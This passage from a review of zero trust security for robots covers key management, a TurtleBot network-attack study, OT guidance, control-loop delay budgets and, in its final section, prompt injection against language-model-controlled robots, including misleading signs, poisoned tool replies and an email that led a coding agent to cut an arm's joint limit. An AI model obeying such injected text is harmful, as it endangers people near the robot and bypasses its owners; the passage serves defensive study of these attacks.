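Key management remains a weak point. DDS allows one authority to sign identities and another to sign permissions, but the standard tools still create a single authority for both, according to *Understanding the security keystore* in the current ROS documentation. Anyone who steals that authority's private key can create an identity for a new device and give it permission to drive. An owner may create one authority per robot or share one across a fleet. Sharing is simpler, but it carries the same risk as the fixed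 keys in Unitree's robots, where one extracted secret worked on every machine. In their announcement of *SROS2*, the tools' developers list the updating of certificates and keys among the shortcomings they want to fix.

### A test on a moving robot

Few studies have put a zero trust design on a physical robot and then attacked it. Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues at Texas A&M University did so in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026). They drove a TurtleBot3 along an elliptical path by sending it velocity commands over Wi-Fi 50 times a second. A TPM on the robot attested its identity and software at start-up, which took 314 milliseconds. A monitoring station collected data on traffic and on the robot's computer, and a separate receiver listened to the Wi-Fi channel.

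The team then carried out four attacks. Three disrupted communication. In the fourth, an attacker on the network intercepted velocity commands and replaced them with forged ones. In the results below, jitter is the variation in how long messages take to arrive.

| Attack | Effect on the network | Effect on the robot | Source of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Wi-Fi disconnection messages | All devices disconnected | Veered off its path | Wi-Fi receiver |
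| Flood of ping messages | Jitter up from 0.5–0.6 to 3–10 ms, packet loss up from at most 0.08% to 0.4–1.6% | Wide turns and late steering | Traffic threshold |
| Flood of connection requests | Jitter up from 0.5–0.8 to 5.6–6.6 ms, packet loss up from at most 0.04% to 0.08–0.4% | Frequent complete stops | Connection threshold |
| Forged velocity commands | Almost no change | Received false speeds | Timing watermark and address check |

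The forged commands were the hardest to notice because they left the usual network measurements unchanged. To detect them, the team added a watermark to the timing of the commands. The controller varies the interval between each command and the next by a random amount:

Δ′ᵢ = Δᵢ + wᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the usual interval before command i, and wᵢ is a random offset from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 20 milliseconds. An attacker who intercepts commands must briefly hold each one to rewrite it, which adds irregular delays and distorts the timing pattern.

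The robot looks for this distortion by calculating the kurtosis of the last 250 intervals. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Gonzales and colleagues report that the kurtosis of the undisturbed watermark stayed between 2.8 and 3.2, and they set the alarm for values below 2.0 or above 4.5. The detector caught all 20 command injections and raised one false alarm in 20 trials without an attack.

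The paper describes this as "complete detection accuracy", but 20 trials are too few to establish that. A detector that catches 83% of attacks would still catch all 20 about one time in 40, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%. One false alarm in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 25%. If each trial covered one observation window, a 5% rate would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

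The detector is also slow. At 50 commands a second, its window of 250 intervals takes 5 seconds to fill, and the warehouse robot would drive 5 metres in that time. The alarm may come before the window has filled with forged commands, but the paper gives no detection times for the watermark.

The size of the random offsets is another problem. Commands sent 50 times a second are 20 milliseconds apart, and the offsets also have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. About 16% of the intervals would therefore be negative, so a command would have to leave before the one preceding it. The sender must have changed those values, but Gonzales and colleagues don't say how. They also don't report how well the robot followed its path with the watermark on. That matters because the defence deliberately adds more timing variation than the floods did. The floods did their damage with jitter of 10 milliseconds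 or less, although they also lost packets and loaded the robot's computer.

The reported kurtosis is also surprising because it stays between 2.8 and 3.2. In windows of 250 samples, the kurtosis of normally distributed noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so it should fall outside that range in roughly half of all windows.

A much simpler check did just as well in this experiment. To intercept the commands, the attacker had to make the network associate the wrong hardware with a known address. The monitoring station compared these associations with a fixed list and detected the change within seconds in all 10 trials. The forged commands worked only because the messages were unencrypted and unsigned. The wheel controller would have discarded the forged commands if DDS-Security had been on. Gonzales and colleagues left DDS-Security off, arguing that cryptography would slow the control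 loop too much on a small computer, but they did not measure the delay.

The experiment provides good evidence that network attacks push a real robot off course and that fairly lightweight monitoring can detect them, but little evidence that the design protects the robot. The alarms appeared on a dashboard, and the paper doesn't show any of them blocking an attacker, stopping the robot or returning it to its path. The warehouse robot's half-second time limit on commands, though not a security feature, would have done more against the Wi-Fi disconnection by stopping the robot. None of the four attacks involved an unregistered device trying to join the fleet, so the test measured how long attestation takes but not whether it keeps such devices out.

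### Official guidance for physical equipment

Governments now recommend zero trust for operational technology (OT), but with reservations. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with four other departments and agencies, calls the blanket use of office-style zero trust in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". Industrial equipment often runs continuously for decades, and much of it uses protocols without authentication. A routine security scan can take an old device offline.

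The CISA guide puts signatures ahead of encryption, which offices use for almost everything, because knowing that a command is genuine usually matters more than keeping it secret. If a certificate expires, equipment that signs its messages but leaves them readable can also keep working, whereas an encrypted system may stop. For devices too old to check signatures, the guide recommends a gateway in front of them to check them instead. It also calls emergency access "non-negotiable", because an operator who has to stop a machine cannot wait for a login problem to be fixed.

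The advice to sign first is hard to follow on a ROS 2 robot. *SROS2* acknowledges that its tools make it difficult to configure authentication and encryption separately.

The Pentagon's guidance is more demanding on paper. The Department of War, called the Department of Defense until 2025, issued *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* in November of that year. It sets out 105 activities, of which 84 are mandatory and 21 are longer-term goals, according to Nexus' *Pentagon Mandates Zero Trust Security Framework for Operational Technology Environments* (2026). The activities include listing every device, issuing certificates to all equipment that can use them, and blocking any device without explicit authorisation. Users must authenticate at the start of each session and again during it, while checks on individual transactions are among the longer-term goals. The guidance sets no deadline,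 as Perez reported for the news site MeriTalk, whereas the Pentagon's office systems must comply by the end of the 2027 fiscal year.

The document separates the operational layer, which contains servers and workstations, from the process control layer, which contains controllers, sensors and motors. A warehouse's fleet server would belong to the operational layer and a robot's wheel controller to the process control layer. Many requirements apply to process control only "as appropriate", so the document protects the computers that send commands to robots more strictly than the parts that carry out those commands.

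The guidance also assumes that implementation "will maintain acceptable process control and safety performance", which matters a good deal for robots. It offers no test of this and leaves each system's owner to establish it. Owners must also install a "break-glass" mechanism, with safeguards against misuse, that returns equipment to its older, insecure protocols if security interferes with an essential mission. This keeps the machinery running when a certificate fails, but an attacker could also use it to turn off the protection.

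The guidance covers logistics and manufacturing but not the internal systems of weapons, so it excludes some military robots. The Department of War plans separate rules for those systems. Its officials also warn that the controls may not stop someone who has physical access to the equipment. Strangers can reach a delivery robot on the pavement more easily than equipment inside a fenced power station.

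### Authentic data can be false

Data that passes every attestation, certificate and signature check is authentic but may still be wrong. If an attacker feeds a laser scanner false signals, the scanner still signs the resulting readings with its genuine key, and the robot accepts them.

The same gap exists when an attacker controls the device. In the campus simulation by Deng and colleagues, the robot that sent false positions had valid certificates. It needed an outdated permission only because it was reporting another robot's position. It could have misreported its own position with just its normal access, and the planner would still have routed other robots around the false position.

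Defenders of zero trust can reply that it keeps checking a device after confirming its identity, which this objection overlooks. Three of NIST's seven tenets require monitoring or reassessment after the first login, and the access policy may take unusual behaviour into account. A device with valid credentials can therefore lose its access when it starts to act strangely. CISA's guidance comes closer to covering physical behaviour. One method it recommends is to define a machine's range of valid behaviour and raise an alarm when the machine leaves that range, much as a simple safety system would.

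The reply is correct about what zero trust includes, but it doesn't supply the missing check. Rose and colleagues describe behaviour in terms of things like usage patterns, software versions and the time of a request. The deceived scanner is normal in all these respects, since it runs approved software and publishes on its usual topic at its usual rate. Only a comparison with the wheel encoders, or with a model of how the robot moves, would reveal the error. A designer can feed that comparison into the policy engine, but somebody first has to build a detector that makes it reliably. CISA cautions that predicting effects on the physical process requires a sophisticated understanding of the system.

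Google has proposed closing part of this gap by checking what a request would do as well as who makes it. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue that older zero trust systems give a user or program access to a whole application, which is too broad now that AI agents make requests far faster than people can. They propose a separate access decision for each action on each piece of data.

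One example is SalesGenie, an AI agent with permission to read sales reports. An employee who works on regional accounts asks it to open a confidential strategy document. Google's earlier BeyondCorp model would allow this because the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and authorised machines. Beyond Zero also considers the employee's assignment and recent activity, and the sensitivity of the document. It asks the employee to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. If the employee doesn't do so, it restricts their access.

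Valente and Zalewski keep this fast by preparing most of the information in advance. Fixed rules make the immediate decision, while slower AI analysis examines patterns of activity and can intervene afterwards. Their paper contains no measurements. Google reports better detection of access abuse in early internal deployments. InfoQ (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who supports the aims but doubts that ordinary organisations can adopt the approach quickly.

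Beyond Zero is designed for company data, but its central idea of checking each action would also be useful on a robot. DDS-Security can allow a controller to publish velocity commands, but it cannot limit speed to 0.5 metres per second near a person and 2 metres per second in an empty aisle, as a check on each command could. Beyond Zero's responses, such as asking for a manager's approval, are harder to use on a robot because a drone has to stay in the air while it waits.

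A check on each action also depends on accurate information. If the laser scanner overstates distances by 50 centimetres, a rule that keeps the robot 30 centimetres from any rack would allow every command up to the collision.

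## Can every message be checked in time for the control loop?

Each signature and permission check takes time, and a robot that waits for the result acts on older information. How long it can wait depends on how quickly its control loop reacts.

### How delay makes a loop unstable

Suppose the warehouse robot is a distance x to one side of its line and moves back at a speed proportional to x. The gain k sets the proportion. With a gain of 2 per second, a deviation of 10 centimetres produces a return speed of 20 centimetres per second. If the controller's information is τ seconds old, then

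ẋ(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

Without delay, the return speed falls to zero just as the robot reaches the line. With a delay, the robot reaches the line while the controller is still correcting an earlier deviation, so it overshoots and has to come back from the other side. The loop is stable if these swings shrink and unstable if they grow. On the boundary between the two, the robot swings at a constant size, x = sin(ωt). That satisfies the equation only if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, which means that the delay is a quarter of a full swing. The loop is therefore stable only if

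k · τ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

With a gain of 2 per second, the loop stays stable at delays of up to 785 milliseconds, and with a gain of 20, up to 79. Performance suffers at much shorter delays, because overshoot begins once the gain times the delay, k · τ, passes about 0.37, which at a gain of 20 is a delay of 18 milliseconds.

The limit applies to the total delay, including the time that the sensors, network and motors take. A loop that runs 50 times a second also holds each command for 20 milliseconds, which has about the same effect as another 10 milliseconds of delay.

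A slow network is less of a problem for the warehouse robot, because its designers can lower the gain. Lowering the gain doesn't always work for a machine that falls over without control. If its uncontrolled deviation x grows at a rate a, and the controller applies a gain k after a delay τ, then ẋ(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ), and no gain can stabilise it once the delay reaches 1/a. For a robot whose uncontrolled tilt doubles every tenth of a second, that limit is 144 milliseconds.

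Variation in the delay, or jitter, is a further problem because a loop that is stable at each of two fixed intervals can become unstable when it alternates between them. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) notes that a controller designed for a fixed interval has no guarantee of stability under jitter. The same is true of the Smith predictor, a standard remedy for constant delay that uses a model to estimate the machine's present state from old measurements. Steinberger and Horn (2020), in *From classical to Networked Control*, show that network delays need a different stability analysis because they vary. Both papers provide tests that can guarantee stability, but only if the variation stays within a known bound, so a designer needs to know the worst delay as well as the average.

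### A budget of 20 milliseconds

*Encryption Effects in Short Range Communications* (Lamb and White, 2026) describes a "persistent objection" from control engineers that encryption is incompatible with real-time safety. Gonzales and colleagues left DDS-Security off their TurtleBot for a similar reason, without measuring its overhead. The concern goes back at least to *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018), which warned that badly chosen security settings could significantly slow a system.

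The TurtleBot received 50 commands a second, which allows 20 milliseconds for each. The most detailed recent measurements of the time DDS-Security would add come from a hospital monitoring system. In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent messages between two desktop computers over Wi-Fi, with and without security. The sender encrypted each message and attached a code, which the receiver checked. The team timed these steps together, so the table reports their combined time.

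| Step | Average time | Share of 20 ms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery over Wi-Fi, without security | 1.9 ms for 32 bytes, 3.5 ms for 8 kilobytes | 10–18% | Gambo and colleagues, desktop computers |
| Signing, encryption and verification | 0.2 ms for 32 bytes, 0.5 ms for 8 kilobytes | 1–3% | The same test, by subtraction |
| Local policy lookup | 0.0014 ms | Under 0.01% | Test of a packet filter on a development computer |
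| Remote policy query | About 4 ms, plus the server's own time | Over 20% | Estimate: two small secured messages |

The lookup figure comes from *RoboShield*, an undated forum post by Amin, a robotics student. The post describes a filter that sits between a robot and the network and compares each packet with a list of rules. The remote query figure is an estimate for a server on the same Wi-Fi. A round trip to a distant data centre can take longer than the whole 20 milliseconds.

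A velocity command contains six numbers and takes up about 48 bytes, so the smaller figures apply to it. Delivery, cryptography and a local lookup together take a little over 2 milliseconds, a tenth of which is cryptography. Gonzales and colleagues used a timing watermark instead of cryptography, and the standard deviation of its random offsets is about a hundred times the average delay from DDS-Security in this test.

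Gambo and colleagues found that security barely changed the longest delays or the spread of delays, because variation in the Wi-Fi itself was much larger. On a wired link, the slowest message sent with guaranteed delivery took less than 3.5 milliseconds without security and about as long with it.

For small messages, security slowed delivery more noticeably on the wired link than over Wi-Fi, because the fixed time needed to encrypt and check each message is a larger share of a shorter delivery time. Some owners also send their robots' traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), whose encryption and routing can add further delay, as *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) notes. Even if DDS-Security and a VPN together quadrupled the 1.9-millisecond Wi-Fi delay, the result would be 7.6 milliseconds, well within the cycle. ROS 2 itself also adds up to 50% to the delay of plain DDS for small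 messages, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026).

### Does this hold on a small robot?

Most robots' computers are slower than desktop computers. The Raspberry Pi 4 on the TurtleBot, for example, lacks the instructions that speed up AES, the cipher in DDS-Security. If cryptography took ten times as long on the Pi as on a desktop, it would take 2 milliseconds for a small message, or a tenth of the control cycle.

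Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, tested ROS 2's security on a real four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer often used in robotics. Another computer on the same Wi-Fi, without valid credentials, repeatedly tried to send velocity commands, and the robot did not move. With security enabled, average processor use rose from 31% to 40%, and the peak rose from 65% to 89%. Peak memory use rose from 2.2 to 3.1 gigabytes while the programs loaded their keys and connected, then memory use settled near its earlier level. These figures come from one representative 15-minute trial, and the secured version also used a different network layout, so cryptography may not explain the whole increase.

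Mejía and colleagues conclude that the protection does not compromise the robot's performance, but they did not measure message delay. Processor use peaked at 89%, which leaves little room for another demanding program, such as one that recognises people in camera images. If the processor runs out of capacity, the controller has to wait for processor time, and its commands arrive late even though each cryptographic operation is fast.

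These results contradict the general claim that cryptography is too slow for small robots. At 50 commands a second, cryptography should use a small part of each cycle on a computer like the Jetson. But the results don't establish a safe upper limit, because none of the tests measured the time needed for a jitter test, which is that of the slowest secured message on a busy robot computer.

The objection is stronger for faster loops and older networks. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 millisecond per cycle, and Wi-Fi delivery takes longer than that even without security. Designers therefore usually keep such loops inside the robot, where the problem may be message size rather than processing time. The basic version of the Controller Area Network (CAN), which links the electronics in many vehicles, carries only 8 bytes of data per message. Jovanov and Pajic (2017) note in *Relaxing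 Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that an authentication code may not fit in the same message as the measurement. Splitting the two across several messages can overload the network, so that some messages arrive late.

Message size matters on Wi-Fi as well, though less. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) modelled how resending lost packets delays ROS 2 messages. It recommends keeping each message within one network packet, typically about 1,500 bytes, or at most five times that size. A signed velocity command fits easily, but a camera image does not.

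### Ways to check less often, or closer to the robot

The most common way to save time is to authorise a session rather than each message. DDS-Security runs its slow steps when two programs connect, and each later message needs only a quick calculation. The TurtleBot's attestation would take almost 16 cycles, but it happens only at start-up. Authorising sessions also leaves time for algorithms that need more computation. *Enhancing ROS 2 (robot operating system 2) security with standardized post-quantum cryptosystems* reports that algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers are feasible on a Raspberry Pi 5. However, if an attacker takes over the controller after it connects, the controller still has its key, so the robot still obeys it.

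Another option is to move the policy decision point next to the robot. *Prezta* (2026) describes this arrangement for industrial equipment. An administrator writes the policy and loads it onto a gateway beside the device. The gateway both makes and enforces each decision, so requests don't have to travel to a distant server. However, the owner has to keep every gateway's copy of the policy up to date, and someone who can reach the gateway may be able to tamper with it. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2026) notes that a central decision point is simpler to manage but can become a bottleneck, and that everything that depends on it may stop if it fails.

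A robot can also request permission from a central server and store the answer. Lotto and colleagues argue that stored permissions need a time limit and a way to cancel them early. If a permission lasts 60 seconds and the robot renews it every 10, the robot can work through any outage shorter than 50 seconds. But if the owner withdraws the permission just after a renewal and the cancellation doesn't get through, a compromised controller can keep driving the robot for 60 seconds, or 60 metres at its usual speed. A shorter limit reduces that distance but makes the robot stop for shorter outages. An attacker who can block the network can also block the cancellation, so the time limit has to work without it and use a clock that the attacker cannot turn back.

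### When the policy server is out of reach

A robot that checks every command with the server must either stop as soon as it loses the connection or accept commands without permission. Cached permissions postpone this choice until they expire. The warehouse robot can then refuse further commands and stop, which loses work, but a drone that did the same might fall.

For urgent actions, Lotto and colleagues propose deciding locally or approving a response in advance. The drone's owner could let permission to accept new destinations expire after a minute but make permission to hover, return or land permanent. An emergency stop also needs permanent permission. However, an attacker can trigger the approved response at will by cutting the connection, and so choose where the drone has to land. In Lotto and colleagues' simulated power grid, the timing of these decisions also affected how the system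 recovered.

### Lighter codes

Older equipment often uses a fixed message format with no room for an authentication code. Wolleswinkel and Ferrari (2026), in *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme*, put the code inside the measurement. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a code from the measurement's leading bits, then overwrites the last L bits with part of that code. The message stays the same length, and old controllers can read it as before.

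The controller loses some precision as a result. If the warehouse robot's position readings come in steps of 0.1 millimetres and the code takes up 8 binary digits, the reading can be off by as much as 255 steps, or 2.5 centimetres. A short code is also easier to guess. Because messages sometimes go missing, the receiver tries the next r keys before it raises an alarm. The chance that an attacker forges T messages in a row without an alarm is at most

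(1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)ʳ)ᵀ

With 8 digits and four keys, one forged message succeeds about 1.6% of the time, but five in a row succeed only about once in a billion attempts.

The scheme never blocks a message. If the code is wrong, the detector raises an alarm, but the controller still uses the reading. This keeps a turbine running when the sensor's and receiver's keys fall out of sync, which Wolleswinkel and Ferrari consider essential. But a false reading also reaches the controller even when the detector flags it, whereas DDS-Security would discard it.

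A single code can also cover several messages. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) uses such cumulative codes and analyzes when a system can use them without delaying signals from sensor to motor. The codes take up less network capacity, but the receiver can't detect a forgery until the code for the whole group arrives.

### Verifying only some readings

Jovanov and Pajic proved that, under certain conditions, verifying only some readings limits the error an undetected attacker can cause, even if the attacker knows which readings will be verified and can falsify the others.

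For example, the warehouse robot's detector raises an alarm when a residual exceeds 10 centimetres. Ignoring sensor noise, an attacker can choose false position readings that keep every residual at exactly 10 centimetres. The estimator adds a fifth of each residual to its position estimate, so the error grows without limit by 2 centimetres per cycle, or 20 centimetres per second, and never triggers the alarm.

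Suppose every tenth reading carries a code that the attacker cannot forge. That reading is accurate, so its residual shows the whole accumulated error. To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to bring the error down to 10 centimetres before the reading arrives. The accurate reading then reduces the error to 8 centimetres. Over the next nine cycles, the attacker can push the error up for five, to 18 centimetres, but must use the other four to bring it back to 10. The error never exceeds 18 centimetres, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who doesn't know which readings the robot will verify has to keep the error at or below 10 centimetres at all times.

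Jovanov and Pajic's theorem covers linear systems with normally distributed noise. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which weighs readings according to how noisy they are, and the detector raises an alarm when residuals are too large. The attacker may know the whole design, including the schedule, and may control the messages from every sensor. The expected error stays bounded if:

- the system verifies the readings from all sensors for f cycles in a row
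- the time from the start of one such block to the start of the next never exceeds a fixed limit
- the attacker cannot forge the codes and barely raises the chance of an alarm

The number f is either the number of independent ways a deviation can persist or grow without correction or the number of successive readings needed to work out the system's full state, whichever is smaller. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, f = 1 is always enough.

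In a simulated vehicle with 100 readings a second, Jovanov and Pajic set a combined error limit based on half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. Without verification, an undetected attacker could push the error past this limit in 4 cycles, or 40 milliseconds. Verifying every 20 or 30 cycles kept the error within the limit, and the 30-cycle schedule verified less than 3.4% of messages. Verifying every 35 cycles did not keep the error within the limit. That schedule also satisfies the theorem, so its error is bounded, but the bound is above the limit. A designer therefore still has to calculate the bound for the particular machine. In a second simulation, of one car following another, the schedule verified two cycles out of every 20.

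Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, extended the idea to systems with bounded noise and to estimators built to tolerate some false sensors. With some detectors, one verification in each interval of bounded length is enough. They also found that without verification, an undetected attacker could make these estimators' errors grow without limit, even if the machine itself was stable.

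These results are most useful on crowded networks such as CAN, since a ROS 2 robot on Wi-Fi can usually verify every message. They also cover only false sensor readings. A forged velocity command acts directly on the wheels, so the robot still has to verify every command.

The bound also applies only to attackers who avoid an alarm. A single unverified reading that is 4 metres off immediately moves the warehouse robot's estimate by 80 centimetres. This triggers the detector, but the theorem doesn't bound the damage that follows. An attacker who blocks the verified messages can also make the gap between them longer than the limit.

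Verification also cannot detect a reading that was already false when the robot signed it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out this limit in ROS 2's security tools.

Finally, the theorem supporting occasional verification covers linear systems, so it does not directly apply to most robots, which are nonlinear. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) constructs an attack on nonlinear systems that drives the machine arbitrarily far from its course while the sensor readings look almost normal. The paper assumes that the attacker can falsify readings continuously, so it doesn't show that occasional verification would fail on these robots.

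## What changes when a language model chooses the robot's actions?

A valid signature shows which program sent a command, but not what led the program to send it. A conventional planner only searches a costmap for a path to a goal, so few things can influence its commands. A language model's choice can depend on almost any text it receives, including a sign on a wall or an email. An attacker who controls that text may be able to move the robot without breaking into it or forging a message.

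### From a request to a movement

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways for a language model to direct a robot. The most restrictive limits the model to a fixed menu of skills. In SayCan (2022), the model scores how well each skill fits the request, and a second learned function estimates whether the skill can succeed in the current situation. The robot carries out the skill with the best combined score. Other systems let the model call tools one at a time. It might request "drive to bay 14", receive the result and choose the next call. A model can also write a whole program that reads the sensors, calculates positions and calls movement functions.

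Vision-language-action (VLA) models are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without producing a readable plan. They usually need new robot data and further training for each new task or machine, but general-purpose coding agents no longer do. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested agents that look at a scene through a camera and write code to move a robot arm without any training on that arm. These agents can also open emails, web pages and files, which gives an attacker more places to put false instructions.

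Most language models are too slow to run the control loop. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports median response times of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three cloud models, long enough for the warehouse robot to complete 37 to 59 control cycles. The model therefore usually sets goals while a conventional controller drives the robot, so an attacker who influences the model has much the same power as one who has taken over the fleet server.

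### How text crosses a trust boundary

A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream, with nothing that reliably separates them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the model should treat only as data. The attack is direct if the false instruction is in the user's request, and indirect if it arrives another way, such as in a document or a camera image.

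In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) traced the possible routes through a design for a ground robot. An edge server near the robot collects sensor data and sends a prompt to a language model in the cloud. The model returns a plan, which the server translates into commands for the robot. The design has two trust boundaries, one around the server and one around the robot. The cloud model is outside both, so they treat its output as untrusted.

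Data crosses these boundaries where the server exchanges messages with the user, the cloud model, an external camera, outside services and the robot, and where the robot senses and acts on its surroundings. Nagaraja and colleagues follow three attacks across several of these crossings:

- **A user's request.** The server checks the form of the request but cannot recognise a harmful purpose. It adds the request to a prompt, along with stored rules, session memory and a description of the scene. If the false instruction prevails over the rules, the model returns an unsafe plan, and the server sends the matching commands to the robot.
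- **Text in front of a camera.** Vision software turns the image into a written description, which goes into the prompt. The words on a sign can then act as an instruction. In a conventional robot, a misleading image might cause the software to misidentify an object, but here it can change the whole plan.
- **A tool's reply.** The cloud model consults an outside service while it plans, and the reply falsely states that obstacle avoidance is suspended in a certain zone. This exchange takes place on the model provider's systems, so the robot's owner has no record of it and no chance to check it.

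If the server saves the false text in session memory, the text may also enter later prompts after the attack ends.

In each case, the final command comes from an authorised server, so it would pass attestation, certificate and signature checks. The design has no independent check on whether the plan is safe, so safety depends on the model's resistance to false instructions. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often these attacks would succeed.

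### How often the attacks succeed

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on robots that use vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text. In simulation, the signs achieved the attacker's aim in up to 95.5% of cases when a drone was tracking an object, 81.8% in autonomous driving and 72.8% when a drone was choosing a place to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the best result was at least 87%. The attackers didn't need access to the vehicle's computer, but a sign with a plain command often failed, so the team had to search for combinations of wording and appearance that worked across many images.

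Sun and Zhang tested three of OpenAI's 2026 models in Codex, the company's coding agent. They placed false instructions in emails, in updates supposedly from a manufacturer, and in the output of the robot's driver software. In simulation, these injections succeeded in 9 or 10 of 11 tasks (82% or 91%), depending on the model and how much reasoning it used. No model declined a task or asked for confirmation.

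In one of these attacks, an email falsely gave 40 degrees as the maximum rotation of an arm's joint, and the agent lowered the configured limit from 320 degrees to 40. The arm could then reach much less of its workspace, and the restriction would persist into later tasks. Sun and Zhang counted such an attack as successful once the setting had changed, even if the arm never moved. None of the five tasks they ran on a real arm involved an injection.

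How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the language model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) attacked a simulated TurtleBot3 running ROS 2 with five language models. Success rates for false text ranged from 0% to 100%, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. False laser readings also misled the one model tested with them. Dorzhiev notes that DDS authentication would stop an unauthorised program from publishing those readings. Even with authentication, a camera would still pass on the text on a box.

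A false instruction can also spread through a fleet. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes simulated household robots controlled by one language model through a shared prompt. Text injected into one robot's observations affected its teammates' actions. Giving each robot a separate call to the model reduced the effect but did not remove it, because the robots still shared a memory. Separating the robots' network connections would not have helped, since the false text travelled through their shared planner.

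Vision-language-action (VLA) models are vulnerable to images that contain no words. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a printed pattern reduced a real robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The result shows that an attacker can make the robot fail, but not that the attacker can choose what it does instead.

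### A zero trust model for physical actions

*When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) extends zero trust to the decisions that lead to a robot's movement. Its Zero Trust Policy Model came out of work on Cobot-Claw, which controls a small industrial robot arm (the UR3e) through typed requests. An orchestrator agent receives each request and delegates work to separate agents for the arm, the camera and the configuration.

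Delegation increases the possible damage from a false instruction. An agent that only reads documents cannot move the arm, but it may pass the instruction to one that can. Ranathunga and colleagues identify five kinds of attack on such systems:

- false input to the sensors
- instructions that spread from agent to agent
- poisoned memory or reference documents
- an agent gaining the use of tools outside its role
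- a series of movements that are each allowed but dangerous in combination

The model responds with 25 types of rule in five layers.

| Layer | Question | Use on the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and delegation | Who is acting? | Traces every delegated task back to a person |
| Cognitive input integrity | What enters the model's reasoning? | Checks the origin of camera data, documents, messages and tool replies |
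| Tool execution authority | May the agent do this? | Checks each movement, its settings and the sequence it belongs to |
| Cross-agent trust propagation | How did the agent get its authority? | Lets each delegation narrow permissions but never widen them |
| Adaptive behavioural governance | Is the behaviour still safe? | Watches for gradual changes and cuts permissions until a person restores them |

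Each rule specifies who is acting, what they are acting on, what condition to check and where to check it. It also specifies whether to permit the action, deny it or defer it to a person, along with any further duty, such as making a log entry. Finally, it sets the level of physical risk at which the response becomes stricter.

The policy model expresses that risk as a physical impact tier from 0 to 4. The system calculates the tier before each tool call:

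tier = max(tool, parameters, surroundings)

The tool's tier reflects what the tool can do in general. The parameters' tier reflects the specific settings, such as speed, and the surroundings' tier reflects what the sensors report nearby.

| Tier | Possible consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No physical effect | Permit and log |
| 1 | Fully reversible effect | Permit and log |
| 2 | Effect that takes effort to reverse, with minor risk | Permit if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
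| 3 | Equipment damage or minor harm | Hold for approval, and deny if none arrives in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or damage to infrastructure | Deny unless the action has dual authorisation |

Suppose an agent asks the arm to sweep slowly from left to right, and both the tool and its settings are in tier 1. The system assigns the action the highest tier among the tool, its settings and the surroundings. In an empty work cell, the surroundings are also in tier 1, so the arm moves and the system logs the action. If a person is standing half a metre from the base, the surroundings rise to tier 3, so the system holds the same movement until a human approves it, and denies it if nobody answers in time.

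Because the formula takes the maximum, a low risk in one respect can't cancel out a high risk in another. An average would have put the movement beside the person at about 1.7, below the tier that always requires approval. But taking the maximum also means that a slower speed can't lower the tier. Someone who works beside the arm all day may get so many requests that they start approving them without looking.

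The calculation also depends on correct information about the surroundings. If an attacker hides the person from the camera, the tier falls back to 1 and the arm moves. Because the system sets the tier before the movement begins, the arm also needs a separate protective stop in case someone walks in while it is moving.

### Should the model choose the speed?

Ranathunga and colleagues tested whether language models would slow the arm down without such a policy. They asked Cobot-Claw to move the arm in a sweeping arc and did not mention speed. In one condition, they gave no other details. In the other two, they added either that a fragile glass object lay below the arm's path or that a person stood half a metre from the base. They ran each condition 10 times with each of two models, for a total of 60 runs.

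Gemma 4 moved the arm's joints at about 0.5 radians per second (29 degrees per second) whether the arm was in an empty space, near a fragile glass object or near a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.42 radians per second in the empty space and slowed near both hazards, but its average was slightly higher near the person (0.21) than near the glass (0.17). Its speed near the person also varied from 0.15 to 0.30 between runs with identical prompts.

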